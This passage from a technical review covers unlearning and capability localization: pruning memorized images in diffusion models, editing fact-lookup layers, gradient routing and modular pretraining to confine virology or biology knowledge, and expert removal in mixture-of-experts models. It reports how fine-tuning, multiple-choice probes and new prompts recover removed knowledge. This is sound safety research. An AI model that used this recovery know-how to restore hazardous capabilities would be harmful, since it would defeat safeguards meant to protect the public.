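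These findings are less independent than they look. In the layers that NeMo prunes, the activations are a fixed linear function of the encoded prompt, so distant inputs will nearly always cause different activations there. Both methods also choose weights based on the activations, so different activations tend to lead to different weights. The researchers found similar variation in the U-Net's other layers, which is harder to explain this way. But they measured it only at the first denoising step, and the different activations could still lead to a common store later. There is strong evidence that these two methods did not find where the model stores an image, but weaker evidence that no such place exists.

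The researchers fine-tune all the weights instead of looking for one. They train the model so that many different triggering inputs produce pictures that resemble the memorized image without copying it, and they mix in ordinary captioned images to preserve quality. After five passes through the data, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced only 2% of the memorized images, and version 2.0 reproduced 6%. FID for version 1.4 improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. The substitute pictures used in training came from models pruned with a local method, so pruning was useful here even though it had not removed any memorized images. Training small add-on modules instead of all the weights did not work.

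Changing weights that apply to every prompt is not enough by itself. ESD does this to erase concepts, but 98% of the images were still recoverable. The remedy's advantage may come as much from training on many varied triggers as from changing every weight. It was also tested on the same kind of input it was trained on, so a different search might recover more images.

Kowalczuk and colleagues warn that memorized images differ from concepts. A model should still be able to draw cars after one copied photograph of a car is removed, but not after the concept of a car is erased. A concept such as nudity has countless acceptable and unacceptable instances, with no single picture to compare outputs against. The result for memorized images therefore does not prove that nudity is spread through the network in the same way. The closest evidence on concepts is the text-free probe from the VisualErase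 study, which recovered nudity after several whole-model edits about as often as from the unedited model. For both memorized images and nudity, tests that used only ordinary prompts had greatly overstated how much was removed.

### A case where careful localization helped

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that researchers had been locating the wrong components. When a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays, some layers first look up the sport from the name and add it to the running vector. Later components then read it from that vector and put it into the form the question requires. Methods that trace effects on the final answer tend to select these later components, but editing them can leave the fact available for another component to read.

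They therefore located the lookup stage by hand. They trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. For facts that do not fall into a few categories, they first found the components that read out the answer and then the layers that supplied them. They fine-tuned only the chosen layers to give new answers, and compared the results with those from editing traced components, random components and the whole model. The tests used three models with seven to nine billion parameters.

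Simple questions in the original format would have missed most of the difference between the methods. When the researchers asked about the edited athletes in multiple-choice form, only the edits to the lookup layers still worked well, beating the other methods by more than 40%. They then retrained each model on the true answers for half of the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited using causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. Finally, using their classifiers, the researchers could still identify the original sport from the early layers almost every time after the tracing-based edits, while edits to the lookup layers disturbed this information much more.

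This is consistent with the findings of Hase and colleagues. They measured whether an edit changes the answer, and edits to many different layers can do that. Guo and colleagues measured whether the change survives new questions and retraining, which depends on which components are edited. They also confirmed that edits guided by tracing often did no better than updating the whole model.

Their success has limits. When they changed every basketball player's sport to golf, and did the same for other sports, most methods performed about equally well. The retraining test was informative for only one group of tasks, because in the others the models relearned either too easily or not at all. An athlete's sport is also an unusually well-defined piece of knowledge. Dangerous expertise may not have a lookup stage, and if it does, finding it would be much harder.

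### Training a capability into a chosen place

Instead of searching a finished model, a developer can decide during training where a capability should settle. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which parts of the network learn from which data. In its simplest form, the method multiplies each weight update by a mask that depends on the training example $x$:

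$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ is the training loss. For a text about viruses, $m$ might be 1 for a small reserved part of the network and 0 for the rest, so only the reserved part learns from that text. The original version masks the gradients that flow through activations, which has a similar effect. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part and briefly fine-tunes the rest to repair any damage.

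Labels are never complete, so a model trained without the labeled virus texts could still learn about viruses from the unlabeled ones. If the labeled texts are instead used to train the reserved part, the model also uses the features that part learns on unlabeled texts about viruses. Its errors on those texts shrink, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one test they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's running vector, and that number also came to represent "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

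On children's stories, routing removed a topic better than data filtering did whenever some stories lacked labels, though it also made the model worse on other stories. A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the reserved part of the model at first damaged its prediction of general text even more than its prediction of virology texts. After repair and then brief retraining on two virology examples, the loss remained 0.182 higher on virology and only 0.032 higher on general text. The virology capability was mostly, but far from perfectly, confined to the reserved part.

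Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made the separation stricter in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Their method, SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking), blocks updates to all weights outside the reserved part when text is labeled as unwanted. It also switches off the reserved part for some of the clearly harmless text, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. Unlabeled text updates every weight. In a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish from 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 (0.7% as many). This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

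The researchers then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. To test the removal, they fine-tuned the model on biology until it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model. This took 350 steps, the same as for a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model treated with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted text, needed only 50 steps. SGTM required about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. These models were too small to test for dangerous capabilities, so the evidence consists of prediction errors.

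Later work extended the approach to larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small removable module for each sensitive field, such as virology or cybersecurity, and train one model that can run with any combination of these modules. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as training a separate model without that field's data. In a first test on stories, however, a model without one topic's module still predicted that topic as well as an ordinary model that was 61% of the way through training. The figure was similar, 65%, for a model trained with that topic filtered out of its data, because general skill at predicting stories carries over. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to reinforcement learning, in which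 a model learns from rewards. It routes updates into modules added to a frozen model, and its monitors consistently miss certain cases rather than mislabeling at random.

All of these methods shape knowledge as a network learns it, whereas REX, introduced by Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tries to move knowledge the network already has. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. It adds eight new experts per layer and trains them on hazardous texts, then trains the original experts on general texts without the new ones. After removing the new experts, the researchers apply a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

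The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. "Further training" means ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instructions from which the researchers had removed life-science material.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| REX, new experts in place | 80.8% | 61.9% | 71.0% |
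| REX, new experts removed | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| REX, removed after further training | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| RMU after further training | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

In Qwen3.5, putting the new experts back restores most of the knowledge, so a large share of it depends on them. But in Intern-S2, removing the new experts before the final cleanup lowered accuracy only from 79.4% to 64.3%, so much of the knowledge was evidently still in the original experts or in parts that every token uses. Qwen3.5's score on a broad test of general knowledge also fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, mostly in biology and health subjects.

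The comparison after further training gives REX an advantage, because Jin and colleagues put the new experts back before fine-tuning and removed them again afterwards, so those experts could absorb whatever hazardous knowledge returned. A developer can do this before release, but a user who downloads the public version does not have the new experts. These figures therefore do not measure how well the removal would survive that user's own fine-tuning.

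Routing also depends on labelled examples of the harm. Virology papers are easy to collect, but a stereotype comes from proportions across the whole training set, so there may be no particular documents to route. A hateful pairing can also combine objects that never appeared together in training.

### Choosing where to intervene

Only a spatial mask requires the harm to occupy a particular region of the image. When the combination of rats and a place of worship makes an image harmful, a safeguard can assess the whole image and then change whichever object is easier to replace. To detect a stereotype, it has to examine many outputs together, and to detect dangerous instructions, it may have to check the whole response before anyone sees it. A developer who cannot detect the harm in time can instead apply a correction to every output, but this also changes harmless ones.

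An intervention can suppress harm without acting where the model stores it. ROME changed facts by editing layers where tracing had found little sign of them. Turning off the few neurons NeMo identified stopped the original captions from retrieving the images, but the images remained in the model. Deletion is harder, and the most durable results came from editing the stage that supplies a fact or from training the capability into a removable part.

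As with the text-free probe, what remains in the model after an edit matters most once the weights are public. On a hosted service, pruning that blocks known captions may prevent most copying, although other captions might still get through. The hateful pairing can almost certainly be restored, since a useful model has to keep both rats and buildings, and a new prompt can recombine them. Even complete removal has a limit for language models. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like data filtering, to be vulnerable to users who put the missing information in the prompt.
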